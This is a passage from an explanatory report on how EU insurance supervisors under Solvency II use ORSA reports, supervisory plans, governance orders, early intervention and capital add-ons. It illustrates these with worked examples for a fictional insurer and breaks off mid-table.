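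EIOPA's suggested criteria for governance include how the insurer carries out the ORSA and whether it uses the results in management decisions. An insurer with plenty of capital can therefore still get a poor governance score, for example if it copied the standard formula into its ORSA report or if its board never discussed the stress tests.

The ORSA is also useful in areas where EIOPA does not mention it. The criteria for the risk profile include stress test results and exposure to catastrophes. Supervisors run their own stress tests, but for a small insurer not included in them, the ORSA report may contain the only results. For capital management, EIOPA suggests looking at how own funds and the SCR are expected to develop, which an insurer has to project in its ORSA.

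A supervisor weighs all this against other evidence, such as regular reporting, early warning indicators, earlier inspection findings and press reports. EIOPA gives the ORSA report no fixed weight and does not want supervisors to derive the risk class mechanically from thresholds and scores. There is therefore no general rule for how far a bad ORSA report will move an insurer's class.

A simple average can illustrate the effect. Suppose the non-life insurer has answered the supervisor's letter and expects its claims shock about once in 20 years. The supervisor then scores each area from 1 (good) to 4 (poor). The scores and the averaging are invented for this example.

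| Area | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Business and performance | 3 | Plans to expand into regions that may have the same weather |
| Governance | 3 | Tested its largest risk, but planned nothing to reduce it |
| Risk profile | 4 | Would lose half its own funds in a 1-in-20 year |
| Valuation | 2 | No known errors, but storm claims are hard to estimate |
| Capital management | 2 | Ratio of 180% today, but 90% after the shock |

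The average is 2.8, which rounds to risk class 3. Without the ORSA report, the supervisor would know about the 180% ratio and the storm exposure, but not about the stress result or the board's response to it. It might have given 2 for governance, 3 for the risk profile and 1 for capital management, which would have lowered the average to 2.2 and put the insurer in class 2.

In this example, the insurer has put itself in a worse class by being frank, which is the disclosure problem described in the previous section. The supervisor could reward this frankness with a 2 for governance, but the average would still be 2.6 and the insurer would stay in class 3.

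### Business model analysis

The revised guidelines add a structured analysis of how an insurer makes money and whether it can keep doing so. Under the draft, supervisors do this analysis at least every three years and after major changes in the insurer's business or risk profile. They may do it within the risk assessment framework or separately, as long as the results inform the rest of the review.

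The supervisor identifies the insurer's risks and studies its market, current business and plans. It then judges whether the business model is viable (earns an adequate return in the short term) and sustainable (can do so over a longer period). EIOPA names the ORSA, the annual report and internal strategy documents as sources for the insurer's risk appetite and main dependencies. The supervisor compares this qualitative information with the reported figures. If the two don't match, the insurer may not be following its own strategy.

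An ORSA scenario can change this analysis, as the non-life insurer's case shows. Suppose the insurer earns €18 million in every year without a severe storm, a 10% return on its own funds of €180 million. If investors require 8%, the business looks viable. But the insurer expects a claims shock once every 20 years, and would lose €90 million in that year. Over 20 years, it would earn €342 million in the 19 ordinary years and lose €90 million in the other. That averages €12.6 million a year, a 7% return, which is less than its investors require.

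The insurer may therefore be selling storm cover too cheaply, and regional expansion could make this worse. This gives the supervisor a reason to examine its pricing that the solvency ratio alone would not have provided. However, the result is sensitive to how often the insurer expects the shock to happen. If it happened once in 50 years, the average return would be 8.8% and the business would look viable again. A supervisor would want to see the storm data behind the estimate before criticising the prices.

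EIOPA stresses that the analysis must not undermine the board's responsibility for running the business. The supervisor can ask why the board accepts a 7% return, but it is still the board's job to set prices and choose markets.

EIOPA also argues that a well-scoped analysis need not take many resources, because supervisors don't have to repeat all the initial work each time. This is plausible for an insurer that sells the same products to the same customers for ten years, but the earlier work will go out of date sooner for one that is expanding quickly, and such insurers often need the analysis most.

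### Writing the supervisory plan

EIOPA does not prescribe a formula for turning the two classes into a plan, and supervisors may combine them into one result or keep them separate. They also consider the specific risks they have found, their own priorities and their available staff.

The 2015 guidelines set no minimum amount of supervision, so a supervisor with limited staff can go for years doing nothing more than reading a small insurer's reports. Under the draft revision, supervisors define a minimum level of engagement for each insurer, based on its size, complexity and riskiness, and complete a full supervisory review of every insurer at least once every three years. The draft still lets supervisors do nothing beyond assessing the regular reports in some circumstances, which is consistent with the three-year requirement if it applies only in the years between full reviews. The final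 guidelines also specify a minimum level of engagement, according to the overview of the final report reproduced in Solvency II Association's *Solvency 2 News, March 2026* (2026).

The plan can specify the subjects to examine, desk analyses, meetings, any inspections, staff time and expected follow-up. Desk analysis is the cheapest way to examine figures and documents. Meetings help more when the supervisor wants to know how managers made a decision. In an inspection, the supervisor's staff visit the insurer's offices, where they can compare its written procedures with what employees do.

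An inspection consists of preparation, field work and written conclusions, to which the insurer can respond. Supervisors may also inspect a company to which the insurer has outsourced work, which is useful when a consultant has prepared the ORSA.

The revision adds rules for joint inspections by two or more national supervisors, with EIOPA taking part where relevant. The draft gives the joint team access to premises, documents and data in IT systems, and lets it ask for oral or written explanations. The team writes joint conclusions, and the insurer's home supervisor decides on the measures. If the home supervisor departs from the conclusions, it must explain why to the other members.

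A plan for the non-life insurer might look like this. The insurer is in risk class 3 in both versions, and only its impact class differs. The activities and staff times are illustrative, because EIOPA sets no such figures.

| | Impact class 4 | Impact class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Desk analysis | Storm losses, reinsurance and business model; 30 days | Answers to a survey of all small property insurers; 3 days |
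| Meetings | Risk manager in March, board in May, finance director in October; 10 days | One call with the risk manager; half a day |
| Inspection | Pricing and storm modelling, two weeks in June; 25 days | None |
| Follow-up | Review of next year's reinsurance contracts; 5 days | Written confirmation of next year's reinsurance; 1.5 days |
| Total staff time | 70 days | 5 days |

The insurer's risks are the same in both columns, but the supervisor spends 14 times as long on it in impact class 4. A team with 700 working days a year could carry out ten of the longer plans or 140 of the shorter ones. If it tried to give every small insurer the longer plan, it would have to leave most of its market unexamined.

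In impact class 1, the supervisor may not inspect the insurer's pricing until the next full review. If the claims shock has a 5% chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once in three years is 14%. The supervisor accepts this risk because its staff can prevent more harm elsewhere. But a destroyed house costs the policyholder the same whether the insurer has a thousand customers or a million. The supervisor uses the impact class to assign staff where the total harm could be largest, so customers of small insurers get less protection from supervision under the same law. The three-year minimum limits this difference but does not remove it.

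Small insurers that share a risk may matter to the market together, even if each is unimportant alone. For example, twenty companies in impact class 1 might all insure homes on the same coast, and one storm could bring down several of them. EIOPA lets supervisors use a common plan for insurers with similar characteristics and risks, which could include a joint survey or an analysis of one theme. The survey in the table is a way to do this with little effort. If several insurers report that they depend on the same reinsurer, the supervisor can reconsider the low priority it gave them.

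### The frequency of other reports

The risk assessment also affects how often an insurer has to submit its regular supervisory report, a narrative account of its business, governance, risks and capital that is separate from the ORSA report. Under the guidelines in force, supervisors can require this report every one, two or three years, and they have to consider the outcome of the risk assessment framework when they choose.

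Supervisors must tell insurers about the frequency, and any change to it, at least three months before the end of the financial year. In 2014, respondents asked for five months' notice so that insurers would have more time to prepare. EIOPA replied that this would be difficult because supervisors need time to receive and use the year's reporting before they decide. It added the words "as soon as possible" but kept the three-month minimum.

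The supervisor might require the non-life insurer to submit its regular supervisory report every year if the insurer is in impact class 4, and every three years if it is in class 1. A three-year cycle saves work for both sides, but it makes the ORSA report more important, because in the years without a regular report, the ORSA may be the supervisor's only detailed account of how the insurer sees its own risks.

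### Changing the plan during the year

Supervisors must consider throughout the process whether an insurer's risk class is still right. Regular reports are one occasion for this, since supervisors must make at least a high-level assessment of them when they arrive. Supervisors must also adjust the supervisory plan in response to what they learn from analyses, inspections and the insurer's answers.

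The draft lists the insurer's willingness to deal with problems as a factor to consider. Suppose the non-life insurer buys reinsurance that pays half the losses from the claims shock, after its board met the supervisor in May. The shock would then reduce its own funds by €45 million instead of €90 million, to €135 million. Ignoring the price of the reinsurance and any change in the SCR, its ratio after the shock would be 135%, which is below its own target of 150% but well above the legal requirement.

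The supervisor might respond by improving the risk profile score from 4 to 2 and the governance score from 3 to 2. The average would fall to 2.2, and the insurer would move to risk class 2. If the insurer were in impact class 4, the supervisor could shorten or cancel the June inspection and use the time for another company.

The supervisor should read the reinsurance contract first. EIOPA tells supervisors to check whether such protection really transfers the risk, and whether it leaves basis risk, the possibility that the payment will not match the insurer's loss. A contract that pays only when wind speed at one weather station passes a certain level might pay nothing for a flood. The insurer could then report an improvement in its next ORSA report even though its exposure had barely changed.

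If the insurer instead began expanding without buying reinsurance, the supervisor could bring the inspection forward. It might also go directly to the ladder of intervention, the ordered set of measures for making an insurer fix its problems.

### Judgement and consistency

EIOPA wants supervisors to use judgement at every stage. Scores reflect only the risks that the method's designers thought of, and supervisors need to be able to respond to others, such as a new product or a conflict on the board. An insurer that knew the exact formula could also improve its score without reducing its risk.

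The draft lets supervisors override the score for any single risk or risk factor when they set the risk class. EIOPA sets fewer explicit conditions for this than for overriding the impact class, where it wants objective evidence and internal governance. This is a little odd, because EIOPA describes the impact class as the more objective of the two. General duties to document conclusions and oversee the process still apply to the risk class, but supervisors would probably do well to apply the stricter conditions to both overrides.

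Small differences in judgement can change an insurer's risk class. In the earlier scoring, a more lenient colleague might give the non-life insurer a 2 for governance because it found and disclosed its main risk, and a 1 for capital management because its ratio is currently 180%. Both scores are defensible, and they would bring the average to 2.4, putting the insurer in class 2 instead of class 3. A third colleague might put it in class 4, arguing that a weakness in one area can destroy an insurer whatever its other scores.

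EIOPA expects comparable outcomes rather than identical ones, since every insurer is different. It recommends written procedures, regular exchanges between supervisory teams and staff rotation. Rotation brings a fresh view of an insurer, but new staff have to learn its business and may miss a change in the ORSA report that their predecessors would have noticed. Supervisors could also have two teams classify the same insurer independently and discuss any difference. This takes more time, so it makes most sense for insurers near the boundary between two classes.

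These methods work within one authority. To compare authorities, EIOPA uses peer reviews, in which experts from national supervisors examine each other's practice in coordination with EIOPA. EIOPA's *Peer Review on the Regular Supervisory Report* (2020) covered a report whose frequency supervisors set partly by risk. This frequency is a practical place to look for inconsistency, because a supervisor that requires the same frequency from every insurer may not be using its risk classes at all. The reviewers' experience of the work helps them recognise a weak explanation. But their own authorities face the same reviews, so they may be reluctant to criticise a practice they share.

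## Orders to fix governance and other measures short of more capital

More capital does little for an insurer whose board sees its stress tests too late to act on them, so supervisors need other ways to make the company change. Solvency II gives them a range of measures, from requesting extra reports to withdrawing the licence, and they can use many of these while the insurer still meets its capital requirement.

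### The supervisor's powers

Article 34 of the directive, as given in EIOPA's *General supervisory powers*, lets supervisors take preventive as well as corrective measures, so they can act before an insurer has broken a rule. They can demand any information they need for supervision, make the insurer test how it would cope with bad events, and investigate at its offices. They can also direct measures at individual board members, and their powers cover work the insurer has outsourced. If the insurer ignores a measure, the supervisor can enforce it, in court where appropriate.

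Article 36 gives supervisors the power to make insurers remedy weaknesses. EIOPA's *Supervisory review process*, which reproduces the article, includes the ORSA in the system of governance, so the power also covers a weak ORSA. The article does not require supervisors to use this power every time, but under EIOPA's guidelines, they should respond to each weakness with measures that match its significance.

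### The standards they enforce

*Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), the original text of Solvency II, makes the board ultimately responsible for the insurer's compliance. The board can delegate the ORSA calculations but remains responsible for them.

Below the board are four key functions: risk management, compliance, internal audit and the actuarial function, which among other things coordinates the calculation of technical provisions. From 30 January 2027 an insurer must put a different person in charge of each one. An internal auditor who also ran risk management would be auditing their own stress tests. Small and non-complex insurers may still combine risk management, compliance and the actuarial function if they manage the conflicts of interest, but internal audit must stay separate.

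The people in charge must also be fit and proper, meaning competent and of good repute. The European Parliament and Council noted in the 2025 revision that the directive provided for checks on new appointees, but that people need to meet the standard for as long as they hold the post. The revised law therefore lets a supervisor require an insurer to remove a director or head of a key function who no longer meets it. It also requires the insurer's internal governance review to cover the board's composition and effectiveness.

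### From finding to follow-up

The July 2025 draft of the revised guidelines sets out how a supervisor goes from finding a weakness to getting a result. Suppose an inspection of the non-life insurer from the earlier sections finds that the board received the ORSA report in February, two months after signing the year's reinsurance contracts. By the time the directors learned that one bad storm season could cut the solvency ratio from 180% to 90%, they could no longer easily do anything about it.

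The supervisor first judges how significant the delay is. A late report on a minor risk might warrant a brief comment in the feedback letter. Here the delay affected the decision that matters most to the insurer's survival, so a formal order is easier to justify. EIOPA wants supervisors to have internal procedures that keep such decisions consistent, proportionate, objective and documented.

The supervisor then tells the insurer in writing what it has to do and, where appropriate, by when. The order might give the insurer until 30 September to change its ORSA timetable so that the board gets the stress results before it renews the reinsurance, and require the insurer to record how the board used them. The supervisor would not need to say how much reinsurance to buy. If the board reads the results in time and decides to keep the risk, the insurer has complied with the order, and the supervisor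 has to decide separately whether the risk is acceptable.

After the deadline, the supervisor checks whether the insurer has carried out the order and, separately, whether the order worked. The insurer might have moved the board meeting to November as ordered, for example, but the board might still have spent only five minutes on the report. The supervisor then updates the supervisory plan, perhaps dropping a follow-up inspection if the board discussed the results properly, or adding a meeting with the chair if it did not.

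### Published orders in Denmark and Norway

Supervisors keep much of this work confidential, but Danish insurers post inspection statements from Finanstilsynet, the Danish financial supervisor, on their own websites. The inspections are broad. *Redegørelse om inspektion i LB Forsikring A/S* describes one from April 2023 that covered management, controls, outsourcing, investments, technical provisions and capital.

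Finanstilsynet's *Redegørelse om inspektion i Thisted Forsikring A/S* (2024) gives a good example of a governance order. The supervisor found that the board could not properly evaluate the company's investment returns, including the results of individual asset managers. It ordered the company to include the board's chosen benchmark in its contracts with external managers. If a manager's contract names a different bond index from the one the board wants to beat, the manager can meet the contract and still miss the board's goal.

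Thisted Forsikring had a solvency ratio of 260% on 30 June 2024, far above the legal requirement, and a higher requirement would not have helped its directors judge their asset managers. The supervisor wrote its statement at the end of the inspection, before it could know whether the contracts would change, so the order is better evidence of what supervisors ask for than of what they achieve.

Finanstilsynet inspected DSV Insurance in June 2025, and a substantial part of its orders concerned updating and formally documenting internal processes. In its reply, DSV Insurance (2026) accepted the orders and agreed that documentation is central to good controls, but wrote that the shortcomings had not materially affected the quality of its insurance operations. It also wrote that it had strengthened its processes before it received the inspection report.

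This may all be true, and it points to a weakness of governance orders. An insurer can write down a process more easily than improve it, and a supervisor can check the document more easily than the improvement. But supervisors also need documents that show how boards use the ORSA. In the Swedish survey, Finansinspektionen often could not tell this from minutes and reports.

A Norwegian case concerns the ORSA more directly. Norway applies Solvency II as a member of the European Economic Area, and its supervisor, like Denmark's, is called Finanstilsynet. In the ORSA section of its report on the marine insurer Skuld, it discussed how the company allowed for climate risk in its models for prices and technical provisions. Skuld had explained that it relied mainly on past climate-related claims already in its data, and that it was working to improve those data. The supervisor replied, citing the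 revised directive, that Skuld should also project past trends forward under several likely scenarios. This wording is milder than that of the Danish orders.

Orders are the usual result of an inspection in Denmark. In 2025 the financial supervisor, Finanstilsynet, issued 501 orders, 25 reprimands, 9 risk notices and 34 other reactions across all the firms it supervises, including banks. That is about three orders for each of the 155 inspections it completed. Orders were down from 721 in 2024, which Finanstilsynet attributed to fewer inspections during Denmark's presidency of the EU Council. It finished 88% of the 2025 inspections within its target of eight months. An insurer with a serious weakness could go through another storm season in that time before the order arrives, which is one reason supervisors also need faster measures.

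### The ladder of intervention

EIOPA expects supervisors to escalate their response as a problem gets worse or milder measures fail. It does not publish a single numbered list of measures, so the table below arranges the main ones from the directive and the draft guidelines roughly in order of severity.

| Measure | When a supervisor can use it |
|---|---|
| Closer dialogue, extra reporting, an extra ORSA | Early signs of trouble, even with a ratio well above 100% |
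| Written order to fix a weakness | Any significant weakness found in the review |
| Order to update or carry out a recovery plan | Solvency is deteriorating* |
| Limits on bonuses, dividends and buybacks | Solvency is deteriorating,* or there is a serious shortage of cash* |
| Removal of a director or head of a key function | The person is not fit and proper* |
| Recovery plan with legal deadlines | Breach of the SCR |
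| Freeze on the insurer's assets | Breach of the MCR or the rules on technical provisions; after an SCR breach, only in exceptional circumstances |
| Withdrawal of the licence | Serious failure to meet legal obligations; compulsory in some cases after an MCR breach |

*Explicit power in the directive from 30 January 2027.

EIOPA tells supervisors to consider a capital add-on when other measures have not dealt with the problem, although they may impose one earlier.

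The right sequence of measures depends on the problem. If the standard formula does not fit an insurer, EIOPA suggests that the supervisor first ask it to replace some of the common parameters with its own, then ask it to develop an internal model, and only then consider a capital add-on. If the chief executive has committed fraud, the supervisor should start with something stronger than an informal meeting. EIOPA concedes that ranking measures by severity is "not always straightforward", because several factors affect how severe a measure is. For example, a ban on dividends costs a listed company's shareholders a lot, but may matter little to a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders.

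Withdrawing the licence is a last resort because it is hard to reverse and directly affects policyholders, so it is a poor threat against ordinary governance failings. A board that knows its supervisor would never close the company over late ORSA reports will worry more about a measure the supervisor might use, such as a limit on bonuses.

### Deadlines after a breach

The 2009 directive sets the timetable for repairing a breach of a capital requirement. Insurers get more time to repair a breach of the SCR than a breach of the lower Minimum Capital Requirement (MCR).

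| | Breach of the SCR | Breach of the MCR |
|---|---|---|
| Inform the supervisor | Immediately | Immediately |
| Submit a plan for approval | Within two months | Within one month |
| Restore capital or reduce risk | Within six months, plus three if the supervisor agrees | Within three months |

The duty to inform also applies when the insurer sees a risk of a breach within the next three months.

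Suppose the coastal insurer finds on 1 March that its own funds have fallen to €95 million, against an SCR of €100 million. It must tell the supervisor at once and submit a recovery plan by 1 May. The plan has to include a forecast balance sheet, estimates of income and expenses, and the insurer's reinsurance policy. By 1 September the insurer must either find another €5 million of own funds or reduce its risks until the SCR is no more than €95 million. The supervisor can extend this deadline to 1 December.

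The extension can be much longer in a crisis that affects a large part of the market. If EIOPA declares an exceptional adverse situation, such as a sharp market crash or a major catastrophe, the supervisor may give affected insurers up to seven more years. They must report their progress every three months, and they lose the extension if they make no significant progress. The long period keeps insurers from all selling assets at once to meet the same deadline, but leaves policyholders with a weak insurer for longer.

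After a breach of the MCR, the supervisor must withdraw the licence if the insurer's plan is manifestly inadequate or if the insurer fails to comply with an approved plan within three months. From 2027, the one-month and three-month periods will also start when the insurer observes a risk of breaching the MCR.

### Intervention before a breach

Nine months may be too short to rescue an insurer that has already lost most of its spare capital, because investors ask for better terms from a company in trouble. The revised directive therefore adds Article 136a, which lets supervisors act when an insurer's solvency position deteriorates, even if it still meets the SCR. They can make the board update or carry out its pre-emptive recovery plan, which some insurers must prepare before any crisis. If an insurer has no such plan, they can order the board to set out the causes of the problem, suitable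 remedies and a timetable. They can also have the board suspend or restrict bonuses, dividends and repayments of own funds.

Article 136a sets no ratio at which these powers begin. EIOPA's draft tells each supervisor to develop its own method, and suggests four numerical triggers:

- a solvency ratio at or below a threshold the supervisor has set in advance;
- a large drop in the ratio;
- a large increase in its volatility;
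- a ratio below the limit the insurer has set for itself.

Supervisors can combine these with qualitative triggers, such as concerns about the board, remarks by the external auditor, falling profits, a major operational failure or financial trouble at the main shareholders. Another trigger is how soon some of the insurer's own funds mature. If an insurer has a ratio of 125% and a fifth of its own funds is subordinated debt due next year, repaying that debt without replacing it would bring the ratio down to 100%.

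When a trigger is met, the supervisor must look more closely, but it may conclude that no measure is necessary. EIOPA describes an insurer as at risk of non-compliance when its solvency position has started to deteriorate and will probably fall below the SCR without remedial action. An insurer that drops to 130% of its SCR after a single loss and stays there may not meet this description.

The draft divides early intervention into two sets of measures. The first consists of closer dialogue, additional or more frequent reporting, and an ORSA outside the yearly cycle. The second, for extreme situations, includes limits on dividends, replacement of board members and a temporary ban on life insurance customers cashing in their policies. The ban comes under a separate power in Article 144b, which covers serious liquidity problems. It lasts up to three months, but the supervisor can renew it. During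 the ban, the insurer may not pay dividends or management bonuses.

The final guidelines of February 2026 keep both early intervention and the ladder, according to the introduction reproduced by the Solvency II Association. But the triggers and the two sets of measures above come from the draft, and EIOPA may have changed them.

Insurers have objected to early action for years. In *Supervisory action before SCR is breached goes beyond Solvency II*, a response to an earlier EIOPA consultation, Insurance Europe asked EIOPA to clarify that non-compliance starts only when the SCR ratio is below 100%. The federation argued that acting sooner would create an unlevel playing field in Europe. EIOPA was then preparing a statement on recovery plans. In the published version, *Supervisory statement on supervisory practices and expectations in case of breach* (2021), it agreed that supervisors need to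 be flexible.

Insurance Europe was right that 100% is the legal requirement, and a supervisor who routinely acts at 130% in effect sets a higher one. But the original directive already allowed preventive measures and required insurers to warn of a likely breach three months ahead. Such a warning would have little value if the supervisor had to wait for the breach before acting. Article 136a largely settles whether supervisors may act early. The concern about unequal treatment is harder to dismiss, because one national supervisor may set its threshold at 110% and another at 130%.

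The AAE (2026), the European actuaries' association, raised a related problem with the indicators that insurers use in pre-emptive recovery plans to decide when to consider remedies. It pointed out that supervisors can use Article 136a before a breach, and argued that only some indicators should react even earlier, because making all of them do so might be too restrictive. This seems sensible, since an insurer with twenty indicators that all react to small changes will soon stop paying attention to them.

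### An insurer below its own floor

In its ORSA, an insurer has to assess whether it will continuously comply with the SCR. EIOPA therefore expects it to choose a capital buffer that can absorb normal changes in its ratio. Suppose the coastal insurer has set its floor at 140%. Property prices then fall, cutting its own funds from €150 million to €130 million. If the SCR stays at €100 million, the ratio falls to 130%.

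The insurer has €30 million more than the law requires, but €10 million less than the minimum its own board chose. To get back to 140%, it could raise €10 million or reduce its SCR to about €93 million, for example by selling property or buying reinsurance. If it instead paid a planned dividend of €8 million, its ratio would fall to 122%.

A rough calculation puts the insurer's chance of ending the year in breach at 15% if it starts at 140% of the SCR and 22% if it starts at 130%. This assumes that gains and losses follow a normal distribution around zero, with a 0.5% chance of losing more than €100 million, and that the SCR does not change. The insurer's ORSA put its real capital need at €117 million, which implies larger swings and raises the 22% to about 25%. The chances would be lower for an insurer whose losses come mostly from rare storms, because it would have fewer years with moderate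 losses.

The same method helps a supervisor challenge a floor that is too low. If the coastal insurer had set its floor at 110%, the fall to 130% would not have crossed it. But an insurer that starts the year at 110% would have a 40% chance of breaching the SCR within twelve months, so that floor would offer little protection. EIOPA says that insurers should base the buffer on their own knowledge of their business, and that supervisors may challenge it.

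Without such challenges, the trigger would penalise cautious insurers. At 130%, an insurer with a floor of 140% would be contacted by its supervisor, while a similar competitor with a floor of 110% would be left alone. A common threshold for all insurers reduces this difference. A mild first response also helps, and EIOPA stresses that early intervention means closer supervision and should not be treated as a capital add-on.

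The IAIS's fictional life insurer has a ratio of 145% and a target of 160%. It has crossed a trigger if the target is a minimum, but may not have if the target is a long-term aim. Before a ratio falls, a supervisor should ask insurers to state which kind of target they are reporting.

For the coastal insurer, an extra ORSA would be a reasonable next step. An insurer must carry one out on its own initiative after a significant change in its risk profile, but its board may argue that a fall in property prices is not significant enough to require one. Under the draft, a supervisor can request the extra ORSA if it sees a risk of non-compliance, and its Article 34 powers to demand information and tests support the request.

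The supervisor might ask the insurer to report, by the end of September, its expected ratio over the next three years, the effect of a severe storm after the fall in property prices, and the ratio with and without the dividend. If the insurer cancels the dividend and expects to be back at 140% within a year, the supervisor can keep watching its quarterly figures. If the ratio is 85% in the storm scenario and the board still wants to pay the dividend, the supervisor has a much stronger case for using Article 136a to stop it.

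## When and how a supervisor adds to the capital requirement

Under Article 45(7) of the directive, which EIOPA's *Own risk and solvency assessment* reproduces, the ORSA "shall not serve to calculate a capital requirement". A supervisor can adjust a single insurer's SCR only under Article 37, which covers capital add-ons, because the other articles listed in Article 45(7) concern groups. To act on the coastal insurer's €117 million estimate, the supervisor therefore has to make its own case for an add-on and issue a decision.

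### The ORSA report as evidence

Before setting most add-ons, a supervisor has to judge how far the insurer's risks differ from the assumptions behind the SCR. The insurer has to assess the same thing in its ORSA, so a frank report gives the supervisor part of the analysis it needs. The coastal insurer, for example, has already replaced the correlation of 0.25 with 0.75 and calculated a gap of €17 million.

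Article 37 allows an add-on only after a supervisory review. EIOPA lists the ORSA report among the sources for that review in its July 2025 draft guidelines. According to EIOPA's *Report on the use of capital add-ons during 2018* (2019), insurers should also tell their supervisor about any significant deviation they detect that could be grounds for an add-on.

The supervisor can't set the add-on by subtracting the SCR from the insurer's own figure, because the insurer may assess its overall solvency needs with a stricter standard or a longer period than the SCR uses. Suppose the coastal insurer had kept the correlation of 0.25 and reached €117 million only because its board wanted about 99.9% confidence. The higher figure would then reflect the board's caution, and the supervisor would have no reason to correct the SCR.

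An insurer that leaves a problem out of its ORSA report can still receive a capital add-on, since the supervisor may find the problem in an inspection or by comparing similar companies. But the supervisor then has to do the whole calculation without the insurer's help, or order the insurer to do it.

### The grounds for an add-on

EIOPA's *Capital add-on*, which reproduces Article 37, gives four grounds for adding to the capital requirement. For each ground, either the article or the Delegated Regulation also requires the supervisor to consider other solutions.

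| Ground | What the supervisor must conclude | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Standard formula | The insurer's risks differ significantly from the formula's assumptions | Requiring an internal model is inappropriate or has not worked, or the insurer is still developing one |
| (b) Internal model | The insurer's risks differ significantly from the model's assumptions, because the model does not capture some quantifiable risks well enough | The insurer has failed to adapt the model in an appropriate time |
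| (c) Governance | Governance falls significantly short of the legal standards, and the insurer cannot properly identify and manage its risks as a result | Other measures alone are unlikely to fix the weaknesses in an appropriate time |
| (d) Adjustments and transitional measures | The insurer's risks differ significantly from the assumptions behind the measure | If the insurer needed approval to use the measure, the deviation is temporary and does not justify withdrawing the approval |

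Ground (d) covers insurers that use certain exceptions when they value their liabilities. Two of these, the matching and volatility adjustments, change the interest rates at which an insurer discounts future claims. The others, the transitional measures, phase in the Solvency II rules for older business.

From 30 January 2027, Directive (EU) 2025/2 will add a fifth ground to the existing four. A supervisor will be able to set an add-on for an insurer that would breach its SCR without a transitional measure and has failed to submit either the required plan for phasing the measure out or the yearly report on it. This ground will be easier to prove than the others, because the supervisor only has to check a ratio and a missed deadline.

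Article 37 also limits add-ons to "exceptional circumstances". EIOPA's *Report on the use of capital add-ons during 2017* (2018) explains that "exceptional" refers to the situation of the individual insurer and does not limit how many add-ons a supervisor may set in one market. But EIOPA also calls the add-on a measure of last resort, for cases where other measures have failed, are unlikely to succeed or are not feasible.

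For the coastal insurer, the main alternative to an add-on is an internal model. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2014) treats requiring a model as inappropriate if, for example, developing it would take resources out of proportion to the size of the deviation. Suppose a model would cost €6 million to build and €2 million a year to run. If investors require a return of 8%, holding an extra €17 million of capital costs about €1.4 million a year, so the model would cost more than the capital. For an insurer with a €1.7 billion gap, the capital would cost €136 million a year, and the supervisor would have good reason to insist on a model. It could still set an add-on while the insurer builds the model.

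Under grounds (b) and (c), the supervisor has to decide how long to wait for the insurer to adapt its model or for other measures to improve its governance. It must consider how likely and how severe the harm to policyholders would be, and may not wait more than six months. Without this limit, an insurer could delay an add-on indefinitely by promising another version of its model.

### When a deviation is significant

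Before setting an add-on under ground (a) or (b), the supervisor has to consider the nature, type and size of the deviation, the likelihood and severity of any harm to policyholders, how sensitive the assumptions are, and how long the deviation will probably last and how much it will vary. Article 279 of the Delegated Regulation adds two thresholds for the percentage by which the SCR would rise if it reflected the insurer's real risks. EIOPA's *Q&A 2124* explains what a supervisor has to justify above and below these thresholds.

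| Increase in the SCR after correction | Is the deviation significant? | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10% | The supervisor may conclude that it is | An explicit explanation of why |
| 10% or more, but less than 15% | Yes, unless the supervisor has strong evidence that it is not | A statement that there is no such evidence |
| 15% or more | Yes | A reference to the legal presumption |

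The coastal insurer's corrected SCR is 17% above its current one, so the supervisor must conclude that the deviation is significant. It still doesn't have to set an add-on, because the other conditions must also be met and Article 37 provides only that supervisors "may" set one. EIOPA, however, wants supervisors to set one whenever the conditions are met, however much capital the insurer has.

There are no percentage thresholds for governance. The supervisor considers how the problem affects the management of the business, the probable financial loss, the likely harm to policyholders and how long the problem will last. It must also ask whether the insurer has failed to introduce a required process or has introduced it badly. It must accept that a small company can organise itself differently from a large one.

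### Calculating the amount

Under Article 282, an add-on for a deviation from the standard formula or an internal model is the difference between two amounts on the same date:

Capital add-on = corrected SCR − current SCR

The corrected SCR is what the formula or model would produce, still at 99.5% confidence, if the supervisor changed it to reflect the insurer's actual risks. The corrected and uncorrected SCRs both exclude any earlier add-on, so that the supervisor does not correct the same error twice.

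The supervisor starts by changing the assumptions and parameters that don't fit, such as the coastal insurer's correlation. If this is insufficient or inappropriate, for example because the formula has no charge for a certain risk, it has to use another method. If the other methods are inadequate too, it may compare the insurer's SCR with those of companies that have similar risks. When it changes parameters or uses an alternative method, the supervisor needs suitable actuarial and statistical techniques and accurate, complete data from the insurer or, if none exist, other data directly relevant to the insurer's business. When it relies on information about other insurers, it has to explain its decision without revealing their secrets.

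An insurer may object that the formula also overstates some of its risks. Suppose the coastal insurer argues that its motor business is unusually stable and that the formula therefore requires €6 million too much capital for it. If the supervisor accepted this, the corrected SCR would be €111 million instead of €117 million. The add-on would fall to €11 million, and the deviation would drop below the 15% threshold.

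The Delegated Regulation normally forbids this kind of offsetting. An insurer can obtain it only if it meets three conditions:

- a sound method exists for calculating the reduction;
- it would be inappropriate to deal with the overstated risk through parameters specific to the insurer or through an internal model;
- the resulting SCR still meets the 99.5% standard.

The test is asymmetrical because insurers have much less incentive to correct a capital requirement that is too low than one that is too high. An insurer that thinks the formula sets its requirement too high can apply to use its own parameters or model.

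For ground (d), the supervisor also has to correct own funds, because a wrong discount rate affects the value of the insurer's liabilities. Here OF stands for own funds, and the corrected amounts are those the insurer would report if the adjustment fitted its assets, liabilities and risks:

Capital add-on = (current OF − corrected OF) + (corrected SCR − current SCR)

Suppose an insurer reports own funds of €150 million and an SCR of €100 million, but the corrected amounts are €140 million and €104 million. The add-on is €10 million plus €4 million, or €14 million. The insurer then has an SCR of €114 million and a surplus of €36 million, the same surplus it would have had using the corrected amounts.

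The law has no formula for governance add-ons. They must be proportionate to the material risks that the weaknesses create, and the supervisor may look at add-ons that it or other supervisors set in comparable cases. One supervisor in EIOPA's 2018 survey calculated an add-on as a percentage of the premiums of an insurer's branch in another country. This method is practical, but it is hard to know whether the right figure is 5% or 15%, and an insurer can dispute the percentage more easily than a recalculated SCR.

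### A worked example

The IAIS's fictional life insurer gave no stress result for its old IT systems and recent cyber incidents. Suppose again that it has own funds of €145 million and an SCR of €100 million. The standard formula bases its operational risk charge largely on premiums and technical provisions, so having old systems does not raise the charge.

After the supervisor asks for the missing scenario, a recalculation that includes the risk gives an SCR of €125 million. This is 25% above the current SCR, so the deviation is significant by law. If requiring an internal model would be inappropriate, the supervisor can set an add-on of €25 million. The second column shows the effect on an insurer with the same risks but less capital.

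| | Own funds of €145 million | Own funds of €120 million |
|---|---|---|
| SCR before the add-on | €100 million | €100 million |
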